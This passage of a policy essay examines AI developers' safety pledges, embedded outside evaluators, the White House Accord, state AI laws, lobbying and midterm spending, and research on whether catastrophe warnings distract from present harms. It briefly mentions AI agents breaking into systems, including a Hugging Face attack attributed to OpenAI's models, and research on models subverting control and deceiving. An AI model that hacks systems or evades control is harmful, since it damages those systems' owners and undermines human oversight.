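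Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0, in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If Anthropic was right that pausing unilaterally would let less cautious companies take the lead, keeping the pledge could have made the world more dangerous.

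If Anthropic and OpenAI are equally advanced and each will pause only with a clear lead, neither will pause, however dangerous their models become. Two months before the change, Stelling and colleagues had warned that several developers judged risk relative to their competitors, and that this could weaken standards across the industry. Companies are also most tempted to skimp on safety when competition is close, so the new condition removes the pledge when it would be most useful.

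Version 3.0 relies instead on published plans and Risk Reports. The nonprofit METR reviewed the February report's section on AI that automates AI research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report depended substantially on evidence Anthropic hadn't published, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. Readers therefore have to trust METR as well as Anthropic about the unpublished evidence.

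By November, Amodei was calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is still a promise to stop, but it depends on a change in the company's opinion, which outsiders can't check. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei hadn't explained how he would discover he was wrong.

### The promises of September 2026

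In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei said the plan was urgent because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

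The promise about evaluators was the only one Anthropic could keep by itself. Amodei wrote that coordination between companies would need government support, partly for legal reasons. Altman replied the same day that independent evaluators with employee-like access were a great idea and that OpenAI "will do the same". The warning thus quickly led to a commitment from a competitor. Amodei's "race to the top" theory is that responsible practices spread because other companies copy them to attract staff and customers.

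But neither man had defined "employee-like". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) had already reported that outside evaluators often got limited access to models, limited information and little time, and that a European code of practice required "appropriate" access without defining the word. The two companies settled their terms a month or two after the promises.

| | Anthropic, 15 October | OpenAI, 16 November |
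|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | METR (six people) | Apollo Research (six people), Goodfire, METR, Transluce |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Conversations with staff | As with a colleague, outside protected subjects | Approved employees, with OpenAI involved for others (Apollo's terms) |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, among other things |
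| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions | Apollo may report publicly and explain the limits on its work |

Anthropic's arrangement is close to what Amodei promised. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the September pledge as permanent access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's staff have offices, company computers and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. If Anthropic removes something from a report, METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Only METR had this level of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, still needed Anthropic's approval to publish.

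The terms seem to have improved under pressure. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

OpenAI's programme is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four respected groups, each with its own subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a study of whether models try to subvert attempts to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

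Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups assessing OpenAI seemed able to talk to its employees and that none could read its internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the groups. Boise State Public Radio reported both positions in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

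*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, because employees are not normally limited to talking to approved colleagues or required to leave after six weeks. Altman gave no deadline, so OpenAI might still keep the promise.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom banking regulators place inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But Anthropic chose METR as an evaluator, and METR's only sanction is to publish what it finds, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can be punished by their regulator.

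Publicity can still be uncomfortable for a company. On 5 November, weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of a year earlier. METR had spent about eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, in a project that began before the September pledge. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* contrasted the finding with Amodei's call to slow down.

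The contrast is awkward for Anthropic, but METR's finding doesn't prove a broken promise. Most of the year that METR measured came before the essay, and Amodei had not committed Anthropic to slow down alone. The report also shows how redactions limit outside checking. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the company had "redacted a lot" and made METR's work harder to check. He gave two plausible reasons, only the second of which concerns safety: the details were commercially sensitive, and they could help others to go faster.

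### The White House Accord

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It has four layers:

- internal controls on what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team to check those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest

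The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that the Accord's signatories agreed to develop common standards, and that the text leaves open the possibility of making its measures law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

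The list of signatories suggests that a company can make commitments without having warned about catastrophe. Jensen Huang, who had compared AI to microwave ovens, signed the same text as Amodei. The Accord followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents, and one clause concerns models that hack into systems. Those incidents probably did more than the warnings to get all six companies to sign, though the warnings may have helped people see the incidents as serious.

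The Accord does better on the five questions than much of OpenAI's framework, because an outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor. It is less helpful about what the auditor must do. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, so a company could comply by choosing an undemanding auditor. Amodei's second step was meant to limit the pace of development, but the Accord sets no such limit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

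At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, representatives of the six companies agreed that the companies would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. For the board committees, the White House said only that companies "will aim" to hold a meeting by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

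Anthropic and OpenAI had evaluators at work by then. The companies had agreed on a timetable for the Accord as a whole, but none of its deadlines had arrived. Outsiders will be able to tell if a company misses a deadline, but the Accord provides no penalty.

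## What developers asked of lawmakers and what was enacted

Unlike the White House Accord, bills usually carry penalties. Since 2022, developers have had to tell lawmakers in Europe and the United States which obligations they would accept. They did so in letters, testimony and lobbying papers, which anyone can compare with the developers' public warnings.

| Measure | Main duty or effect | What developers did | Outcome |
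|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (drafts of 2022–23) | Strict duties for "high-risk" AI | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft sought lighter duties for general models | In force since August 2024, with separate duties for general models |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Shows developers how to comply with the Act | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed; xAI signed one chapter; Meta refused | In use, but voluntary |
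| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety plans, audits, liability for catastrophe | OpenAI, Google and Meta objected; Anthropic sought changes, then leaned in favour; Musk supported it | Governor vetoed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI lobbied against it, then in 2026 asked for more | Governor signed it |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Much the same as SB 53 | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version | Governor signed it, without the original audit duty |
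| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Shield from liability for catastrophe | OpenAI supported it, then disowned the shield; Anthropic opposed it | No vote |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | SB 53's main duties plus annual outside audits | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it; trade groups opposed it | Governor signed it |

All three American laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. None requires the kind of licence that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023.

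### What OpenAI asked of the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties, such as traceability and human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. In 2022 European lawmakers were deciding whether general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything, should count as high-risk by default. Three OpenAI employees raised the company's concerns with European Commission officials that June, and OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper in September. Perrigo (2023) revealed both in the TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, just after Altman had spent a month touring world capitals and calling for global regulation.

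OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. In June 2023 the European Parliament approved a text that dropped earlier wording treating such models as inherently high-risk. It gave powerful general models a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and preventing illegal content. The text also left out an amendment that OpenAI had wanted scrapped, which covered systems whose output people might mistake for human work. OpenAI had also asked for exceptions in schools and workplaces, such as for drafting exam questions or job descriptions. The text exempted systems that only assist a human decision, which Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now thought "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

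This was Parliament's position for the last round of negotiations, although TIME called it the final text. The Act that came into force in 2024 also requires developers of the most powerful models to test for systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. So OpenAI avoided the duties it had objected to but later became subject to others aimed more directly at preventing catastrophe.

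In the white paper, OpenAI came close to saying that its own policies made strict rules unnecessary, as the substitution argument would predict. It described its safeguards, called its approach "industry-leading", and complained that the law might still treat all its general-purpose systems as high-risk. Leufer summarised this as "trust us to self-regulate".

But OpenAI's argument relied on its voluntary safeguards, not on any warning of catastrophe, and it sent the paper eight months before the extinction statement. Google and Microsoft were lobbying in the same direction, so it is hard to say how much of the change OpenAI caused. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views.

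The white paper doesn't flatly contradict Altman's Senate testimony either, because he wanted licences mainly for future systems. But the combination suited OpenAI well, because it would have meant strict rules for models that nobody had built yet and light ones for the models OpenAI was selling.

In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the most severe risks, and not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The companies whose leaders warn of catastrophe accepted more of the code than Meta did, but so did Microsoft, whose chief executive had said he wasn't worried.

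### California's two attempts

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down. The state could also have sued them over a catastrophe, which was the most controversial provision, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*.

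Altman, Amodei and Musk had all warned about the same danger, but they took different positions on the bill. OpenAI opposed it and argued that the federal government should handle such risks. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to sue over poor precautions before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted many of the changes, and Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, although xAI would have had to comply with it.

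Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This objection doesn't fit the substitution argument. If that argument were right, we would expect him to have said that developers were already handling the problem.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor without the liability provision. OpenAI had lobbied against it. According to *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critical commentary by nomadsvagabonds, the company sent Newsom a letter in August 2025 asking him to give developers a "safe harbor" from California's rules if they complied with federal or international ones. OpenAI also told him that large firms could absorb compliance costs but young companies often couldn't. The law largely addresses that objection, since only developers with annual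 revenue of $500 million or more have to publish a framework.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make the same law stricter. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company wanted developers to monitor their models for serious incidents and meet tougher security standards during training and testing. OpenAI made the request a month after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, and the proposed requirements addressed almost exactly what had gone wrong in that incident.

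Darren Kimura, the head of a company that specialises in controlling AI systems, said that such rules could create a "moat" around established developers, but he also thought they might be necessary. The moat would only appear if the rules applied to smaller firms. Even without that, the law would have cost OpenAI less than a large competitor that hadn't started this monitoring, because OpenAI was already paying for much of it, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". The law would also have stopped OpenAI from dropping the monitoring later.

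### The Illinois liability shield

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed most openly in April 2026, over who should be liable if an AI model helped to kill a large number of people. Senator Bill Cunningham had filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), in the Illinois Senate in February. The bill defined a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

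A developer would not be liable for such a harm if it met three conditions:

1. It had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. It had published a safety and security protocol, and had followed it before releasing the model.
3. It had published a report at the time of release that summarised its risk assessments and what it had done about the risks.

Suppose someone uses Halden's model to make a virus that leaves 150 people seriously ill. Under ordinary negligence rules, the survivors could try to prove that Halden had been careless. Under SB 3444, if Halden had its documents in order, they would have had to prove recklessness, which roughly means that Halden knew about a serious risk and ignored it. If the same virus had infected only 90 people, this protection would not have applied. The bill therefore protected developers from ordinary negligence claims over the harms that their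 leaders describe as the most serious.

The document requirements were easy to meet. A protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, danger thresholds and safeguards, and the bill set no minimum standard for any of them. The developer had to state "whether and how" it would use outside testers, but it could say that it wouldn't use any. A company that already had a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI had signed the year before, or by letting a federal agency test its models. A developer didn't need new documents for a model it expected to be much like one it had already evaluated.

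OpenAI supported SB 3444. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Wired the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. In CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, OpenAI said it wanted consistent rules across the states, with penalties like those in California and New York. SB 3444 had no such penalties, and a developer that ignored its own protocol would only have lost the liability shield.

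Anthropic's statement that a good law should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" exaggerated the shield, which didn't cover reckless developers or smaller disasters. But two law professors were nearly as critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter legally when an activity is highly dangerous, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set "the bar very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" and thought companies would get near-total protection from claims over extreme events in exchange for very little.

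Limits on liability can be reasonable if the public gets something in return. Since 1957 American law has capped what the nuclear industry pays after an accident, but it also makes reactor operators buy insurance and contribute to a common fund for victims. SB 3444 created no such fund. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would originally have given developers a defence against injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified them. Someone outside the company would at least have judged whether its precautions were good enough.

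Anthropic backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3261. It would have required developers to publish a safety and child protection plan, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents, and made them liable if a model seriously harmed a child. Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 is modest evidence of sincerity, since the shield would have protected Anthropic too. But if the experts who spoke to Munis were right that the bill was unlikely to pass, Anthropic gave up little by opposing it.

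By mid-May OpenAI had backed away from the liability shield. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, wrote to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to a Transformer report reproduced in Miller (2026), *It's just a bill*. She said that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules, and that it had been "silent" on the shield, which some people took as an endorsement. That explanation is hard to accept because the shield was the bill's main provision, and the safety documents were only the conditions for getting it.

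The Illinois Senate never voted on SB 3444. The deadline moved from 15 May to 22 May, and on 22 May the bill went back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026).

### The fight over audits

In the same week that OpenAI disavowed the shield, Transformer reported that both companies had endorsed SB 315, a successor to SB 3261 that focused on catastrophic risk. The Illinois House passed it unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first American state law to require outside audits of large developers. The firm's summary of the law's duties doesn't include SB 3261's liability for harm to children.

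From 2028, developers must hire an independent auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Developers must also report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties, but people injured by a model can't sue under the law.

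The law firm Akerman called SB 315 "intentionally modest", because the auditor checks whether a company complies with its own policies. A developer with a vague framework will find the audit easy to pass. Developers will also choose and presumably pay their auditors, so the law reduces auditors' dependence on the companies they examine but doesn't remove it.

Even this modest duty met strong resistance. The RAISE Act originally contained a similar one, but it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. In Illinois, three trade groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress, argued that an audit law was premature because there were no certified auditors or agreed standards. The Center found this argument weak because,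 although the gap is real, developers have until 2028 to prepare, and a law that requires audits gives people a reason to train as auditors. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct.

Google and Meta belong to CCIA, so they can help pay for opposition to a bill without opposing it under their own names. This makes their positions harder to judge than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

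OpenAI called SB 315 "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". On the day the House passed it, OpenAI published a new governance framework designed to match the three states' requirements. The company had endorsed the bill about two months before its models attacked Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain the endorsement.

### Political money

American companies and their owners also influence laws by spending money to help elect lawmakers. Much of this money goes through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of these groups led the fight over AI in the November 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants a light national framework, and its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Public First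 wants stricter regulation, and its backers include Anthropic and Amodei (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 (two races undecided) | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on the Bores race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

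Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). By late October the two biggest networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), which summarizes an analysis in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

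The money could still have worked as a threat. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told WIRED that Leading the Future had tried to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety". Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress and lost his primary in June. His defeat might discourage other legislators from sponsoring safety laws. But Leading the Future's $8 million may not have decided the race, since Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him.

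OpenAI says it worked with New York to help establish safety rules, but its president, Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, the network that campaigned against the law's author. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave about $50 million during the election cycle, mostly to Republican campaigns. The New York Times reported that in September he backed out of giving the network another $25 million (cited in Daily Caller News Foundation, *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*). A donor's personal views can differ from his company's, but a legislator considering whether to sponsor an audit bill has to take both into account.

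In 2025, Meta set up its own political committees to support industry-friendly candidates in state elections. Musk spent more than $445 million on the midterms, much of it to help Republicans in Texas, a cause too broad to reveal much about his views on AI rules. Anthropic's support for Public First is consistent with what its leaders say in public. It also gives the company some influence with the people who write the rules it will have to follow.

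### National rules as a floor or a ceiling

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. National rules could give developers more obligations or fewer, depending on whether they override stricter state laws. For example, a federal law that only required developers to report serious incidents would add a duty in states with no AI law. Illinois would keep its audit requirement if the federal law allowed stricter state rules, but lose it if the law overrode them.

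The industry and the Trump administration have mostly sought federal limits on state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Amodei had publicly opposed the ban. That December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the administration's actions was a statute, and that the privacy group EPIC disputes the commission's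 power to override state laws.

The administration had more success in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

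In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the Illinois law. After the election, Trahan announced a rewrite that would leave stronger state laws in force.

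In 2025, OpenAI wanted compliance with federal rules to excuse developers from California's. But by 2026 it was describing the three state laws as the start of a national standard, which it called "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois's SB 315 lets a state agency identify equivalent or stricter federal requirements that developers may meet instead. If OpenAI wants more accountability as well as simpler rules, it could support a federal minimum at least as demanding as the Illinois law.

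### What officials did with the warnings

In Britain, a warning fairly clearly prompted the government to act. The day after the extinction statement in May 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said publicly that his government was looking at the risk very carefully. Within weeks he announced an international summit on AI safety, and around the time of the summit in November he launched the institute that later tested Claude Mythos Preview. The institute gave the government expertise, but Britain did not pass a law allowing the government to block a model or fine a developer.

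In the United States, Altman's 2023 request for licensing persuaded two senators, but Congress did not adopt it. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Pritzker explained signing SB 315 by saying that Congress and the president ought to pass similar laws but were unwilling because many of them were "captive to special interests". By his account, industry influence in Washington made a state law more necessary.

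In September 2026, President Trump and his advisers dismissed the warnings as self-interested. Axios reported that Trump thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. Later that month he signed the Accord with several of the companies that had been giving the warnings. Trump had been trying to stop states from regulating AI since 2025, so although a critic could see the Accord as a clear substitute for a law, it probably didn't replace one he would otherwise have supported.

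The timing of the laws doesn't show a simple effect of developers' warnings in either direction. The warnings were prominent in 2023, but Congress passed nothing. California and New York passed their laws in late 2025, when Altman, at least, was writing mostly about AI's benefits. SB 315 had cleared the Illinois legislature by the end of May 2026, so the warnings that June and the break-ins that companies disclosed in July can't have caused its passage. Anthropic's April warning about Mythos might have helped.

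*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. If Congress passes a safety law in 2027, it will be even harder to explain, because the warnings, the break-ins, anger about data centres and the change of majority will all be plausible causes. Historians may be able to separate them if legislators' drafts and letters become public, as OpenAI's did in Brussels.

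The failed bills are more informative about substitution. Newsom's stated reason for his veto was unrelated to developers' promises, Utah's bill failed after the White House attacked it, and New York dropped the audits because of industry opposition. There is no evidence in any of these cases that lawmakers gave up a duty because a company's warning had reassured them. The EU white paper and SB 3444 come closest to substitution, but in both cases the reassurance was meant to come from a company's published safeguards rather than its warnings.

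### Whose words match their lobbying

Anthropic's lobbying has matched its warnings more closely than OpenAI's has. Anthropic signed the EU code, endorsed SB 53 and SB 315, opposed the liability shield and helped fund candidates who want regulation. The main exception is SB 1047, where it asked for less enforcement before a disaster, which fits poorly with its warnings about irreversible harm.

OpenAI's public statements and lobbying diverged from 2022 to 2025 but became more consistent in 2026. It now supports audits and stricter monitoring, although it backed SB 3444 as recently as April. In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) also strongly endorsed a bill on a present harm, California's SB 1119, which aims to protect children who use companion chatbots.

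Google's record is mixed. Hassabis signed the extinction statement and Google signed the EU code, but the company objected to SB 1047 and belongs to a trade group that opposed the Illinois audits. Musk's record is consistent with his warnings about catastrophe, since he backed SB 1047 and xAI accepted the safety chapter of the EU code. xAI also sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, which dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring. Colorado replaced that law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

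For years, Meta resisted the rules, which was consistent with its chief executive playing down the danger. Its refusal to sign the EU code has become harder to reconcile with its leaders' statements since one of them, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity might lose control of superintelligence.

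## Whether talk of catastrophe displaces action on present harms

The distraction hypothesis is that attention to catastrophic risk, in legislatures and in public debate as a whole, reduces attention to, or action on, the harms that AI already causes. For example, a legislature that spends its session on AI and biological weapons may run out of time to address sexual deepfakes. Critics have made this argument since 2023. They repeated it in September 2026, as warnings of catastrophe intensified, in articles such as Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). Marcus wrote that month that constant focus on the end of the world had made the situation worse.

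The hypothesis combines three claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

1. People who hear about catastrophe worry less about present harms. An experiment could confirm this by showing warnings to some participants and not to others, and then comparing how much the two groups care about, say, discrimination.
2. News media and legislatures neglect present harms. Good evidence would be a legislator who dropped a bill on deepfakes to make time for one on catastrophe, or a fall in coverage that nothing else explains.
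3. Money and expertise move away from present harms. Grant records could confirm this, as could specialists who say they changed subject because of the warnings.

A falling share is not enough to confirm the second or third claim. Suppose newspapers publish 90 articles on the present harms of AI and 10 on extinction one year, then 160 and 40 the next. The share about present harms falls from 90% to 80%, even though newspapers publish 70 more articles about them. The warnings displaced coverage of present harms only if newspapers would otherwise have published more than 160 articles on those harms in the second year.

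### How warnings could distract

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. Their version has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate the public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation.
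- AI companies frame the discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on possible future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion follows logically from the premises, so Swoboda and colleagues ask whether the premises are true. (Risto Uuk, one of the group, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so he has a side in this debate.)

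They find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the investment boom. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth and could also explain why fear of extinction grew at the same time. Even if the warnings did attract money, some of it could pay for work on present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues think AI executives are prominent because they are rich and powerful. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing down the danger. Many signatories of the extinction statement were academics and others who don't share the executives' interests.

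The reply on framing is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That shows a company responding to a present harm that embarrassed it, but one incident is little evidence of what the industry prefers to discuss. They also wrote before Altman and Amodei raised their fears with the UN Security Council. They accept that companies could distract people by talking abstractly about future systems and explicitly playing down current harms, but they think this would be risky because a frightened public might demand more regulation immediately.

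Some politicians have acted on present harms despite talk of catastrophe. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk, in 2024 but signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement.

Their main objection to the second premise is that attention isn't always zero-sum. A rule requiring companies to test their models could reduce both kinds of risk. But they concede some trade-offs. Someone worried about discrimination might want a developer to remove biased and toxic material from its training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that would achieve nothing. If the developer has one budget, the two will disagree about how to spend it.

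These objections weaken the argument but don't show that its conclusion is false. Warnings could draw researchers or grants away from work on present harms even if they attracted no investors and gave executives no extra influence.

### What people worry about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording them publicly in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

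Each study had four groups. One read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate risks, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

Study 1 took place on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 participants in the United States. Study 2, on 21 May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Study 3, on 13 June, had 4,800 in the United States. Participants rated three things:

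- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause a problem or be capable of causing it
- **Likelihood:** how likely the problem is within ten years
- **Impact:** how significant the problem would be if it occurred

Hoes and Gilardi used the capability question in Study 1, then realised that answers to it might mix likelihood with impact. So they asked about each separately in Study 2 and used all three questions in Study 3.

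The existential headlines made people more afraid of existential risk, raising the capability rating for such risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. A distraction effect would also have lowered the ratings for immediate risks. The table shows how much the headlines changed those ratings compared with the control group, with p-values in brackets, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

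| Rating of immediate risks | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, and the only significant one, in Study 1, is a rise in concern about immediate risks. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

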